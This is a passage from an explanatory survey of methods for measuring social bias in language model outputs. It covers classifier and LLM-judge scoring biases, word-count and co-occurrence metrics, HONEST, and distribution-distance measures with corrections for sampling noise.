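| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 35.9% | 29.3% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| CTRL, opinion style | 26.5% | 16.2% | 10.8% | 8.5% |
| CTRL, thought style | 35.1% | 27.6% | 8.8% | 6.7% |

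Women had the larger share of negative regard only in GPT-2. In the other five sources, negative regard was more common for men, as was negative sentiment. The apparent conflict may therefore come more from GPT-2 than from the proxies.

The positive texts are better evidence that sentiment and regard diverge. Men had more positive regard in all six sources, but positive sentiment was about equally common for both genders (17.0% for men and 17.8% for women, not a statistically significant difference). An evaluator who looked only at sentiment would conclude that the texts slightly favoured women, and would miss that they more often presented men as admirable.

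### Scorers have biases of their own

A toxicity score also does not depend on who is being hostile to whom. If a model writes, "The bride cried when her father-in-law called her a stupid, ugly pig," a toxicity classifier may well flag the sentence because of the insult. A metric that compares men with women would then count it as a toxic text about a woman. But the bride is the victim, and the narrator does not endorse the abuse. If a model often portrays women as victims, that may be a bias worth reporting, but it is a different bias from insulting them.

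Classifiers can also mistake dialect for hostility. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which classifiers flagged African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other text. A story whose Black characters speak this dialect could therefore get a higher toxicity score than an equally friendly story in standard English. Masking the characters' names would not prevent this, because the dialect would remain.

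Researchers can test the scorer itself with sentences that differ only in the demographic group they mention. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "I am a Black woman and I love this song" and the same sentence about a White man. Both express the same feeling, so a sentiment tool that scores them differently is biased. Zhang and colleagues analyzed widely used fairness datasets and found consistent differences between demographic groups across datasets and scoring methods.

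In *Social Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Gao and Wan (2022) ran a similar test on tools that grade the quality of generated text. They took image captions about men, made a female version of each, and compared both versions with reference captions that mentioned no gender. BLEURT, a trained metric, scored the male version higher in 90% of 340 pairs from one dataset and 97% of 203 pairs from another. BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, scored the two versions equally every time. The difference in BLEURT's scores was small (in the first dataset, the average was 0.339 for the male versions and 0.325 for the female versions), but bias studies are meant to detect small, consistent differences. BLEURT measures quality rather than bias, but like the toxicity and regard classifiers, it starts from a pretrained language model and could pick up associations from the same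 kind of text.

### Language models as judges

A language model can do the scoring if the evaluator gives it a prompt containing the text, the criteria and the permitted answers. The model returns a label or a number. The evaluator can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt, without collecting thousands of labelled examples, and can ask about things that sentiment tools do not measure.

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini separate refusals and irrelevant replies from real answers to their open-ended tasks, and identify answers that came with a warning about stereotypes, neither of which VADER could do. They scored essays and stories for framing, argumentation and tone, from 1 (no bias) to 4 (explicit bias), and counted a score of 3 or more as stereotypical. A judge with such instructions could recognise that the bride in the earlier example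 is a victim.

The drawback is that the scorer is now the same kind of system as the model under test. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) warns that such a scorer may inherit or amplify biases from its training data.

### How well judges agree with people

Several studies have compared judge models with people on social bias specifically. For *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), four people labelled 100 generated stories on matters such as who the main character was and how the story allocated status. Two judge models matched the majority human label in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the question. *FairI Tales* (2025), which covers bias and stereotypes in India, reports agreement above 90%, but for half of the responses compared, the judge's task was to choose the better response, not to decide whether a text contained a stereotype.

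Raw agreement can also be high by chance. If a judge and a person each call 90% of texts unbiased, they will agree on 82% of them even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In this example, an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges on general tasks. When the judges compared chatbot answers, raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. The gap depends on the dataset, so these numbers do not carry over to social bias. However, an agreement rate such as the one in *FairI Tales* is hard to interpret without a similar correction for chance.

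LLM judges are more dependable on some questions than on others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed fairly well about explicit signals, such as whether a model had refused a request, but much less about cultural sensitivity, which they also interpreted differently across languages. Many bias questions are more like judging cultural sensitivity than spotting a refusal.

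Human raters in the study for *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* also had difficulty giving consistent bias scores to individual texts. Overall, their scores followed the judge's, though over a narrower range. This supports using a judge to compare averages over many texts more than using it to decide whether a single text is biased. However, averaging removes only random errors. If a judge consistently scores texts about one group more harshly, adding more texts will make the wrong result look more certain.

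### Judges also treat groups differently

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested how 19 models label 20 messages, each written in both standard English and African American English. Eighteen of the models rated the African American English versions as more toxic, and all 19 rated them as angrier. On average, the share of "yes" answers rose by 9 percentage points for toxicity and 15 for anger. Replacing the older classifiers with language models has therefore not removed the dialect problem. In a separate experiment that changed only the names in short biographies, most differences were much smaller, at a few percentage points or less.

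Judges' standards can also depend on which group a text attacks. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models answer ten questions about social media comments, on matters ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide. They analysed the answers with a model from educational testing, which separates the strictness of an examiner from the quality of the exam paper:

log(P(k) / P(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ − β

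The left side compares the chance that a rater picks answer k with the chance that the rater picks the next milder answer. On the right, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme the question is, and τ is the threshold for answer k. α is the rater's general tendency to choose milder answers, and β is the additional tendency when the comment targets a particular group. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed θ and δ at values from human ratings, so α and β show how the models' ratings differ from people's.

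All nine models had a lower α than the median human rater, so they found hatefulness more readily. More importantly for bias tests, 82 of the 126 values of β were statistically significant. Every model found hatefulness in comments about Muslims more readily than its general strictness would predict, and most found it less readily in comments about gay people. If these judges scored a model equally hostile to both groups, it would appear more hostile to Muslims. But β is measured against human ratings, and people may have double standards of their own, so a large β shows that a judge and people disagree about a group without showing which is right.

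Spelling errors can have a similar effect. Ryu and colleagues gave four judges 3,822 short responses to questions about two named people, such as which of two tired employees lacked stamina. Each judge classified a response as supporting one person, which the researchers counted as biased, or neither, which they counted as neutral. They then added typing errors to about 30% of the longer words and repeated the test. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, changed 240 verdicts from neutral to biased and only 2 from biased to neutral. For GPT-5.4 the numbers were 30 and 24, a difference that chance could explain.

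The test did not establish whether the person chosen was the one a stereotype would suggest, so it measured a tendency to take sides more than a tendency to see stereotypes. The result is still a reason to avoid small, older judges for informal text. If a model uses more slang and looser spelling when writing about one group, such a judge could find more bias in those texts because of the spelling.

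### Whether more judges help

One safeguard is to repeat the scoring with a different judge. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) used GPT-4o to find gender differences in 19 categories of persuasive language, then repeated the analysis with a Qwen model. The two sets of results had rank correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments. Replacing words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones hardly changed the findings, which suggests that the judge's scores did not depend only on those words.

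Agreement between judges is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this on general tasks by combining judges' votes. Taking five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it made almost the same errors each time. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have with independent errors.

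Checking a judge against another language model has the same weakness. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a judge to detect bias in models' written reasoning and measured its accuracy against labels from Llama-3-70B. If the judge and Llama-3-70B both missed the same stereotype, the judge's answer would count as correct.

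## Counting words: gendered terms, associations and word lists

A word count needs no classifier or judge model, so anyone can check it by hand. The result depends on which words the evaluator counts and on the formula that turns the counts into a score. Either choice can change which group a model seems to favour.

### Gendered terms

The simplest method is to count gendered words. For BOLD, Dhamala and colleagues listed nine male terms (he, him, his, himself, he's, man, men, boy and boys) and the nine matching female ones. A text counts as male if it has more male terms, female if it has more female terms, and neutral if it has neither. This suits prompts that mention a profession but no gender, because any gendered words in the text come from the model.

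Of GPT-2's 4,153 texts about science and technology, 127 counted as male and 17 as female. Of its 1,173 texts about healthcare, 31 counted as male and 52 as female. Both results fit a stereotype, but so did the original Wikipedia sentences about science and technology, of which 54 counted as male and 6 as female. GPT-2's male-to-female ratio for science and technology (7.5) was lower than Wikipedia's (9.0), but Wikipedia's ratio is very uncertain, since three more female sentences would have lowered it to 6.

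These numbers are small because most texts about a profession never mention a gender. Across all professions and sources, only 6.57% of texts counted as male or female. The list also omits words like "mother" and "king", so a text about a mother or a king counts as neutral unless it contains a word that is on the list.

### Words that appear near gendered terms

Counting gendered terms shows how often men and women appear, but not what the text associates with them. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, measured this with a co-occurrence score. For each word w, apart from gendered terms and very common words such as "the", they compared how likely it is to appear near female and near male terms:

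bias(w) = log( P(w | female terms) / P(w | male terms) )

A word equally likely near female and male terms scores 0. A word twice as likely near female terms scores 0.69, and one twice as likely near male terms scores −0.69. The score for a whole collection of texts is the average of the absolute values, |bias(w)|. Without the absolute values, "nurse" at +1 and "engineer" at −1 would cancel out. But the average no longer shows direction, so a collection in which every stereotype was reversed would get the same score.

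Bordia and Bowman trained small language models on three collections of text and scored the models' output for gender bias. When they counted the ten words on either side of each word, the scores were between 0.51 and 0.74. A score of 0.7 means a word is about twice as likely to appear near one gender's terms as near the other's.

They also tried an unlimited window in which more distant words count for less. For the model trained on Wikipedia articles, this raised the score from 0.70 to 3.48. The choice of window also affected whether a method for reducing bias seemed to work. On news articles, a mild version of their method lowered the ten-word score from 0.51 to 0.38 but raised the unlimited-window score from 0.43 to 0.85.

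Later studies changed other details. *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* (2019) used a list of 223 pairs of gendered words. *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (2023) put the male terms in the numerator, so a positive score there means a word is more common near male terms. Readers therefore need to check each paper's definition before comparing scores.

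### Why rare words look biased

An average of absolute log ratios is above zero even when a text has no gender bias, because chance makes the counts uneven. For example, if female and male terms are equally common, a word with no gender association is equally likely to appear near either. If the word appears only four times, it may still appear near one gender's terms more often than the other's by chance.

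| Split of the four appearances | Probability | Absolute log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Two and two | 3/8 | 0 |
| Three and one, either way | 1/2 | log 3 = 1.10 |
| Four and none, either way | 1/8 | Infinite |

If the evaluator drops words that appear on only one side, the expected score is (1/2 × 1.10) / (7/8) = 0.63, which is within the range Bordia and Bowman found for generated text. Their scores are not necessarily mostly noise, because chance affects frequent words much less, but the average alone cannot show how much of a score is due to chance.

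Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, give a formula for this uncertainty. If a word appears a times near female terms and b times near male terms, the standard error of its log ratio is approximately

√(1/a + 1/b).

If a word appears twice near female terms and twice near male terms, the standard error of its log ratio is 1. With 200 appearances near each, the standard error is 0.1. A word that appears three times near female terms and once near male terms has a log ratio of 1.10, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to 3.4. In English Wikipedia, "nurse" had a log ratio of 1.32, so it was 3.7 times as likely to appear near female terms as near male terms, but Valentini and colleagues ignored any word with fewer than 100 appearances.

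The log ratios of occupations had a correlation of 0.69 with the share of women in those occupations in the US, which rose to 0.79 when noisier estimates were given less weight. The score therefore partly reflects the actual make-up of the workforce, and reflecting it counts as bias under some standards but not others.

Noise also makes comparisons unfair when one model has produced less text than another, because more of its words will be rare. An evaluator can estimate the noise by randomly relabelling each gendered term in the text as female or male and computing the score again. Only the amount by which the original score exceeds this baseline is evidence of bias.

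### Words that suggest a gender

Dhamala and colleagues wanted to include words that suggest a gender but are missing from their list. They used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which each word appears. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction, g, and each word's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector w and that direction:

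b = (w · g) / (|w| |g|)

The score is close to 1 for words aligned with "she", close to −1 for words aligned with "he", and 0 for neutral words. Ordinary word vectors also contain stereotypes, so the word "nurse" alone could cause a text to be classified as female. The score therefore uses vectors from which earlier researchers had removed the gender component of words that are not gendered by definition.

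The word scores then have to become one score for the text. Most words are neutral, so a plain average would be close to 0 for almost any text. Dhamala and colleagues proposed two alternatives. Gender-Wavg is a weighted average in which strongly gendered words count for more:

Gender-Wavg = Σ sign(bᵢ) bᵢ² / Σ |bᵢ|

Gender-Max is simply the score of the most strongly gendered word. In both cases a text is female at 0.25 or above and male at −0.25 or below. For a text of three words with scores of 0.6, −0.1 and 0, the formulas give different results:

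| Formula | Calculation | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.6 − 0.1 + 0) / 3 | 0.17 | Neutral |
| Gender-Wavg | (0.36 − 0.01) / (0.6 + 0.1) | 0.5 | Female |
| Gender-Max | Largest absolute value | 0.6 | Female |

The choice of formula can also reverse a finding about a model. These are the results for the same 3,009 texts about arts and entertainment, all written by BERT:

| Metric | Male texts | Female texts | Male-to-female ratio |
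|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-Max | 133 | 153 | 0.86 |
| Gender-Wavg | 122 | 104 | 1.17 |
| Matching listed words | 104 | 68 | 1.52 |

BERT wrote more often about women as measured by Gender-Max, but more often about men as measured by word matching and the third metric. Only the word-matching difference is too large to attribute easily to chance, because the counts are small enough that the other two results are compatible with an even split. An evaluator who reported one metric without a significance test could have claimed a bias in either direction.

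All three metrics agreed well with people. Crowd workers labelled 1,020 texts about professions as male, female or neutral:

| Metric | Rank correlation with human labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matching listed words | 0.88 | 85% |
| Gender-Max | 0.91 | 91% |
| Gender-Wavg | 0.92 | 89% |

These correlations are much higher than the ones for sentiment (0.52) and toxicity (0.58), probably because a person's gender is easier to identify in a text than the text's tone. The metrics made different mistakes. People agreed with only 60% of the neutral labels from word matching, mostly because its short word list missed gendered texts. The vector metrics more often labelled a text male when people considered it neutral.

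The published rates imply that people labelled only about a quarter of this sample neutral, whereas more than 93% of the full collection came out as neutral. Agreement on the full collection could therefore be quite different. Agreement would also confirm only that a metric detects gender, not that an uneven split between men and women is unfair.

### Lists of hurtful words

Other word lists contain insults. Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021), in *HONEST*, combined 15 templates, such as "X dreams of being a", with 14 male and 14 female terms, which gives 420 prompts in each of six languages. They took each model's K most likely completions and looked for words from HurtLex, a multilingual list of hurtful words sorted into categories such as animals, crime and prostitution. The score is

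HONEST = completions with a listed word / (number of prompts × K).

With K = 20, the English version of GPT-2 scored 13.0% and BERT-base 3.6%. BERT filled each blank with one word while GPT-2 could write several, so the gap does not show that GPT-2 is more hurtful. If each word had a 1% chance of being on the list, a one-word completion would be hurtful 1% of the time and a ten-word completion 9.6% of the time. The choice of K can also change which model scores worse. When Nozza and colleagues used only the top completion, RoBERTa-large had 11 hurtful completions and BERT-base had 5, but with the top 20, BERT-base had the higher rate.

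The overall score also does not show differences between groups. A model that produced insults about men and women equally often could have the same score as one that produced insults only about women. The separate categories do show such differences: on average across the BERT and GPT-2 models, about 9% of completions for women contained words from the prostitution category, compared with 1.4% for men.

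Even then, a difference between groups can come from the word list. General insults appeared in 12.3% of completions about men and 9.2% of those about women. Nozza and colleagues attribute this to HurtLex, which gives many insults only in their male form. The Italian list includes "cretino" (a male moron) but not "cretina", so a completion that used "cretina" for a woman would not raise the model's score. They conclude that their results underestimate the problem. The missing words do lower the total, but they also distort the comparison between men and women.

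The list also makes the opposite error, counting words as hurtful even when they are not insults. It counts "He is gay", for example, which Nozza and colleagues accept need not be hurtful. They argue that a model still should not give sexual orientation as its first completion of a general sentence. But a developer could improve the score by stopping the model from mentioning gay people at all. In their 2021 survey, Sheng and colleagues relay a similar warning that removing every text with a "bad" word from training data also removes text written by marginalised people.

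Scores are comparable only between studies that use the same word list. In *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package that includes HONEST, users supply their own list, and the one in the usage example has six words.

### Who chooses the words

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 well-known papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and others took words from psychology, census data or crowd workers. Some lists contained stereotypes. One list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so a test using it would count those words as mentions of housework. Lists of typical Black and white surnames both included Harris and Robinson.

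Antoniak and Mimno tested whether the choice of list matters by measuring how closely different lists of female terms were associated with unpleasant words in book reviews. The lists gave similar results in reviews of romance novels, but the results varied widely in reviews of history and biography. The study used word vectors rather than counts, but a count depends on its list at least as much, because it ignores every word not on the list.

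### Finding the words without a list

Evaluators can also use the generated texts to determine which words matter. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe people, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 2,700 descriptions, 90 from each model for each of 15 combinations of race and gender. They then looked for words that set a group apart from the groups that American English tends to treat as the default, which they took to be white people and men.

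Ranking words by their log ratios would not work, because rare words have the most extreme ratios. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) showed this in *Fightin’ Words* with US Senate speeches on abortion. The odds of a Republican using the word "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, a higher ratio than for forms of "baby" (5.4). Excluding words below a minimum count did not solve the problem, because the most extreme words were then those just above it.

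Cheng and colleagues used the solution from *Fightin’ Words*. It first adds a small number of imaginary appearances, α, to each word's count in both groups, based on how common the word is in the other texts. This pulls the ratios of rare words towards zero. It then divides the result by its standard error. For two equally long collections in which a word appears a and b times, the result is approximately

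z = log( (a + α) / (b + α) ) / √( 1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α) ).

With α = 1, a word that appears twice for one group and never for the other has a z of 0.95. A word that appears 60 times for one and 20 times for the other has a z of 4.2, although its log ratio is slightly smaller. Cheng and colleagues kept words with a z above 1.96. For Asian women, a word had to pass this test against both descriptions of white people and descriptions of men.

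The words for Asian women included "petite", "delicate" and "silky", and those for Black women included "strength" and "resilience". VADER rated none of the top words for any group as negative, and the descriptions' average sentiment scores were very high, at 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5. A sentiment test would therefore have missed these stereotypes.

A fixed list was misleading in a different way. Cheng and colleagues counted words from a published list of stereotypes about Black people and found that GPT-3.5 used them more in its descriptions of white people than of Black people. This happened because the model often called people "tall" and "athletic", whatever their race.

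The method still requires judgement. It produces a list of words, including obvious ones such as "Asian" and "her", and someone has to decide which of the others are harmful. Cheng and colleagues see "resilience" as part of a myth that Black women can endure anything, but another reader might see it as a compliment. The prompts for white people also named their race, yet the words that set them apart were mostly neutral physical details such as "blue" and "blond", with nothing like "heritage" or "culture". This suggests that naming race in the prompt doesn't fully explain why the other descriptions focused on it.

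### What word counts detect and what they miss

Word counts can distinguish between kinds of praise. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) compared reference letters that ChatGPT and another model, Alpaca, wrote for men and women. The letters tended to use stereotypical words for each gender, and those for men had more language about initiative and achievement. The letters for men were also more positive overall. A sentiment score would have shown that difference, but not that women received a different kind of praise.

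An evaluator can count words from lists for warmth and competence. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) used lists from social psychology and counted warm, cold, competent and incompetent words separately. It divided each count by the number of words in the text, excluding very common words. "Kind and friendly" and "skilled and confident" are both positive, but the first phrase would count as warm and the second as competent.

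Simple word counts ignore how words fit together. "She is not competent" counts as praise because it contains "competent", unless the software handles negation. Counts can also assign a description to the wrong person. "He said his sister was brilliant" contains two male terms from BOLD's list and no female ones, so the text is classified as male, and "brilliant" appears near "he" and "his" even though it describes a woman.

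Word lists miss harmful sentences that contain no listed word. "Women are good at cooking", for example, contains no hurtful word, and Nozza and colleagues left such sentences, which they call benevolent sexism, to future work. *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models* (2022) used HONEST on nine models and also scored whole sentences for toxicity, because the word list might miss subtle or implicit offence.

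### Word lists in other languages

Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that most fairness datasets are only in English. Translating an English word list can change what it measures. The English words "his" and "her" show the owner's gender. The French equivalents, "son" and "sa", agree in gender with the thing owned, so "sa voiture" can mean either his car or her car. In German, "sie" can mean "she" or "they", so a simple count would treat many groups of people as women. Finnish has one pronoun, "hän", for both "he" and "she", so a count in Finnish has to rely on nouns and names.

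Co-occurrence scores have a further problem in languages where adjectives change with gender. In French, a clever man is "intelligent" and a clever woman is "intelligente". If the software treats these as different words, each will appear mostly near terms of one gender and have a large absolute log ratio. The text will then look biased even if it calls men and women clever equally often.

Reducing each word to its dictionary form before counting would fix this, and would also let "cretina" match "cretino" in the Italian list. But it can hide differences in meaning. In Spanish, "zorro" (fox) can describe a cunning man, while the feminine form, "zorra", is a common sexual insult.

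Comparing scores between languages is also risky. French models had some of the highest (worst) HONEST scores, and the Spanish and Portuguese models did best overall. Nozza and colleagues say these differences could come from the training data or from how each language uses swearwords. The lists may also cover some languages better than others, so a model could get a low score just because its language's list is missing more of the insults people use.

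## Comparing distributions over many outputs

A word list or a sentence scorer can identify a single insulting text, but other biases appear only across many texts. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about a doctor, and the doctor is a man in 90 of them. No single story is objectionable, since many doctors are men, but the stories as a group rarely show a woman as the doctor.

The total variation distance measures how far such a collection is from a chosen standard, called the reference distribution. If pᵢ is group i's share of the outputs and qᵢ is its share in the reference distribution, then

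TV = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

The distance from an even split between men and women is ½ × (|0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5|) = 0.4, which means that 40 of the 100 doctors would have to change gender to match it.

The choice of reference is a value judgement. If 60% of the country's doctors are men, the same stories are 0.3 away from the real workforce, and if 90% are men, the distance is 0. Some requests come with their own standard. *B-score* (2025) had GPT-4o choose a digit in 1,000 separate queries, where an unbiased model would choose each digit 10% of the time. Even at the highest temperature tested, GPT-4o chose 7 about 40% of the time. A request for a story about a doctor has no such standard, so the evaluator has to choose a reference, as with the nurse stories.

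The choice of reference distribution sometimes depends on what data is available. When Zhang and colleagues checked how well the HolisticBias dataset represents different groups, they used population figures as the reference for gender. For age, ability and body type, they lacked reliable figures and used an even distribution. The shares in an even distribution depend on how the evaluator divides people into categories. For example, splitting "over 60" into two categories raises older people's share of the reference.

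The reference also affects how to interpret a claim that a model amplifies society's biases. Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, collected more than 10,000 completions from a model and concluded that it appears to amplify societal biases. A model that matched the real workforce exactly would not amplify its imbalances, but the doctors or nurses in its outputs could still be far from an even split.

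### How often groups appear, and in which roles

The HELM benchmark, from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), applies total variation to counts of gendered and racial terms. In its worked example, four short texts contain five male terms and two female ones:

½ × (|2/7 − 0.5| + |5/7 − 0.5|) = 0.214.

HELM uses the same formula for stereotypes, counting only the terms that occur with a particular word. In the example, "mathematician" occurs with three male terms and one female term, which gives 0.25. The default reference is an even split, though the formula allows others. With that default, the highest possible score is 0.5 for two groups and 0.8 for five, so gender and race scores aren't directly comparable.

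The score also doesn't show whether male or female terms are more common, since five female terms and two male ones would give 0.214 as well. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, as in "male nurse", so a count of gendered terms can overstate how many nurses in the texts are men.

Equal counts can hide unequal roles. Suppose each story has a star student and a struggling student, and the star is always White and the other always Latino. Each group makes up half of the characters, so the distance from an even split is 0. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) uses a subordination ratio to detect this:

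R = P(group | subordinate role) / P(group | dominant role).

Minority groups appeared far more often once the prompts included a subordinate character. In Claude 2.0's stories about learning, the ratio for Latino male students was 1,308.6. The numerator cannot exceed 1, so Latino students must have made up fewer than one in 1,300 of the male students in the dominant role. Such a ratio shows a clear direction, but its exact size is uncertain because a few more Latino students in the dominant role would change it greatly.

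### The distance between two sets of scores

Total variation suits categories such as gender, which have no order. Sentiment scores do have an order, which the distance between the baker's and the accountant's texts took into account. This is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least that one group's scores would have to move, on average, to match the other's. If both groups have n scores, the evaluator sorts each list from lowest to highest and computes

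W₁ = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the scores in position i.

Suppose four texts about group A have sentiment scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, and four texts about group B score −0.8, −0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. Both means are 0, so comparing them shows no bias, even though the texts about A are bland and those about B are either hostile or full of praise. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores is 0.8, because every score would have to move by 0.8 to turn one set into the other.

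If B's scores were −0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the Wasserstein distance would fall to 0.1. Total variation would be 1 in both cases, because A and B share no scores. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance to compare models' survey answers with people's, because moving an answer from "strongly agree" to "agree" should count for less than moving it to "strongly disagree".

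For scores between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues derived the same distance from demographic parity by averaging over every possible cutoff τ:

W₁ = average over τ of |P(A > τ) − P(B > τ)|.

On this scale, A's scores in the example become 0.5 and B's become 0.1 and 0.9. Any cutoff between 0.1 and 0.9 produces a gap of 50 percentage points, and any other cutoff produces none. The average gap is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is half the earlier result because the scale is half as long.

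The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference between the means, so it helps to report both. If the two values are equal, each score in one group's sorted list is at least as high as the score at the same position in the other's. If the distance is much larger, as in the example, the groups differ mainly in the spread or shape of their scores.

### Comparing more than two groups

Huang and colleagues turned the distance into two scores, and lower is better for both. For each attribute, they wrote 10 templates, filled them with 10 countries, 29 occupations or 34 first names, and sampled 1,000 continuations of every prompt.

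The individual fairness score compares counterfactual prompts. With M templates and K groups, it is

IF = 2 / (M × K × (K − 1)) × Σ W₁(Pₘₐ, Pₘᵦ),

where Pₘₐ is the distribution of scores for template m and group a, and the sum covers every template and every pair of groups. For 29 occupations there are 406 pairs, so the score averages 4,060 distances.

The group fairness score first pools all the texts about a group, whatever their template. It then compares each group's distribution, Pₐ, with the distribution for all groups together, P*:

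GF = (1/K) × Σ W₁(Pₐ, P*).

Pooling scores across templates can hide a bias. Suppose texts about men always score 1 on a template about work and 0 on a template about family, while texts about women do the reverse. The individual fairness score is then 1, the worst possible, but the group fairness score is 0 because each group has the same mix of zeros and ones.

Either score can also improve for the wrong reason. A model that ignored the occupation in the prompt would score well because it would treat all occupations alike. When Huang and colleagues applied the strongest version of one debiasing method to a model trained on news, the share of continuations that mentioned the occupation fell from 9.9% to 1.8%. Sheng and colleagues found that the scores also favour decoding methods that produce less varied text.

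Czarnowska and colleagues sort fairness metrics into three families by what they compare. Pairwise metrics, such as the individual fairness score, compare groups two at a time. Background metrics, such as the group fairness score, compare each group with a common standard, either all the texts or only those about a privileged group. Multi-group metrics compare all groups at once, for example by subtracting the lowest score from the highest.

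These comparisons can give quite different numbers for the same texts. In the following example, one group has a mean sentiment of 0.1 and all the others have 0.5.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result for 4 groups | Result for 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Average gap between two groups | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Background | Average gap from the overall mean | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Multi-group | Highest mean minus lowest | 0.40 | 0.40 |

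The model treats the disadvantaged group equally badly in both columns, but adding well-treated groups dilutes the two averages. Czarnowska and colleagues saw this dilution in their experiments and recommend publishing the result for each group. They also found the opposite problem in two influential metrics, which add up the gaps without dividing by the number of groups, so adding groups can raise the score.

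### Why the distance is above zero without bias

Suppose a model treats two groups identically, and its texts about each score 0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half. If the evaluator samples one text per group, the Wasserstein distance is the absolute difference between the two scores, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average distance is therefore 0.5, even though the model has no bias. Averaging over thousands of prompts would not bring this down to 0, because distances are never negative and so cannot cancel out, whereas signed differences in means would average 0.

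Sampling more texts per prompt reduces the average distance for this unbiased model. With n texts per group, the distance averages approximately 1/√(πn), so halving it takes four times as many texts.

| Texts per group | Average distance without bias |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

Scores between 0 and 1 are most spread out when half are 0 and half are 1, so these figures are also a rough upper limit on the noise in Huang and colleagues' results. The distance of 0.13 they found between the baker and the accountant, with 1,000 texts each, is far too large to be noise. In a smaller test, where people rated the sentiment, the distance between 50 texts about a designer and 50 about an accountant fell from 0.333 to 0.056 after debiasing. Sampling alone could produce a distance of 0.056, so it is unclear from this test whether any bias remained.

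In *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, Hung (2026) explains that the inflation gets worse when researchers compare several measurements at once. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size for a single score, but with the cube root for three scores compared together, such as sentiment, toxicity and regard, so halving it then takes eight times as many texts.

Sampling noise also inflates comparisons across many groups. If a model produces toxic text 10% of the time for each of ten groups, and an evaluator samples 50 texts per group, the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates will average about 13 percentage points by chance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that many common summaries of differences between groups are too high for this reason, especially when some groups are small. The measured variance between groups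 is too high, on average, by the mean sampling variance of the groups' results, which an evaluator can estimate and subtract. On a real dataset, disparities in a classifier's performance were significant under uncorrected measures but not after the correction.

### Building a baseline

As with word counts, an evaluator can estimate the noise by shuffling the group labels. In Hung's version, the researcher pools the scores of both groups, deals them at random into two sets of the original sizes and computes the distance between the sets. After B repetitions, if c of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the original one,

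p = (1 + c) / (B + 1).

If 9 of 999 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.01. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of how well models imitate random processes, also subtracts the average shuffled distance from the original. Hung accepts a similar subtraction as a descriptive measure, but warns that the result is not an unbiased estimate of the true distance.

In Hung's simulations, the shuffling test raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, as intended, but it often missed subtle differences. When one group's values were more polarised than the other's, it detected the difference in 8% to 78% of runs, depending on how strong the polarisation was. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment.

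Bootstrapping, which resamples each group's scores with replacement, can produce a confidence interval that excludes zero even when there is no bias. The original scores already differ by chance, so the interval centres on an inflated distance between the groups.

A simpler baseline is the distance between two random halves of one group's texts. The halves are smaller than the original groups, which makes the baseline too high. For the unbiased model in the table, 100 texts per group give an average distance of 0.06, but two halves of 50 give 0.08. Generating a second full-sized set of texts about the same group avoids this problem.

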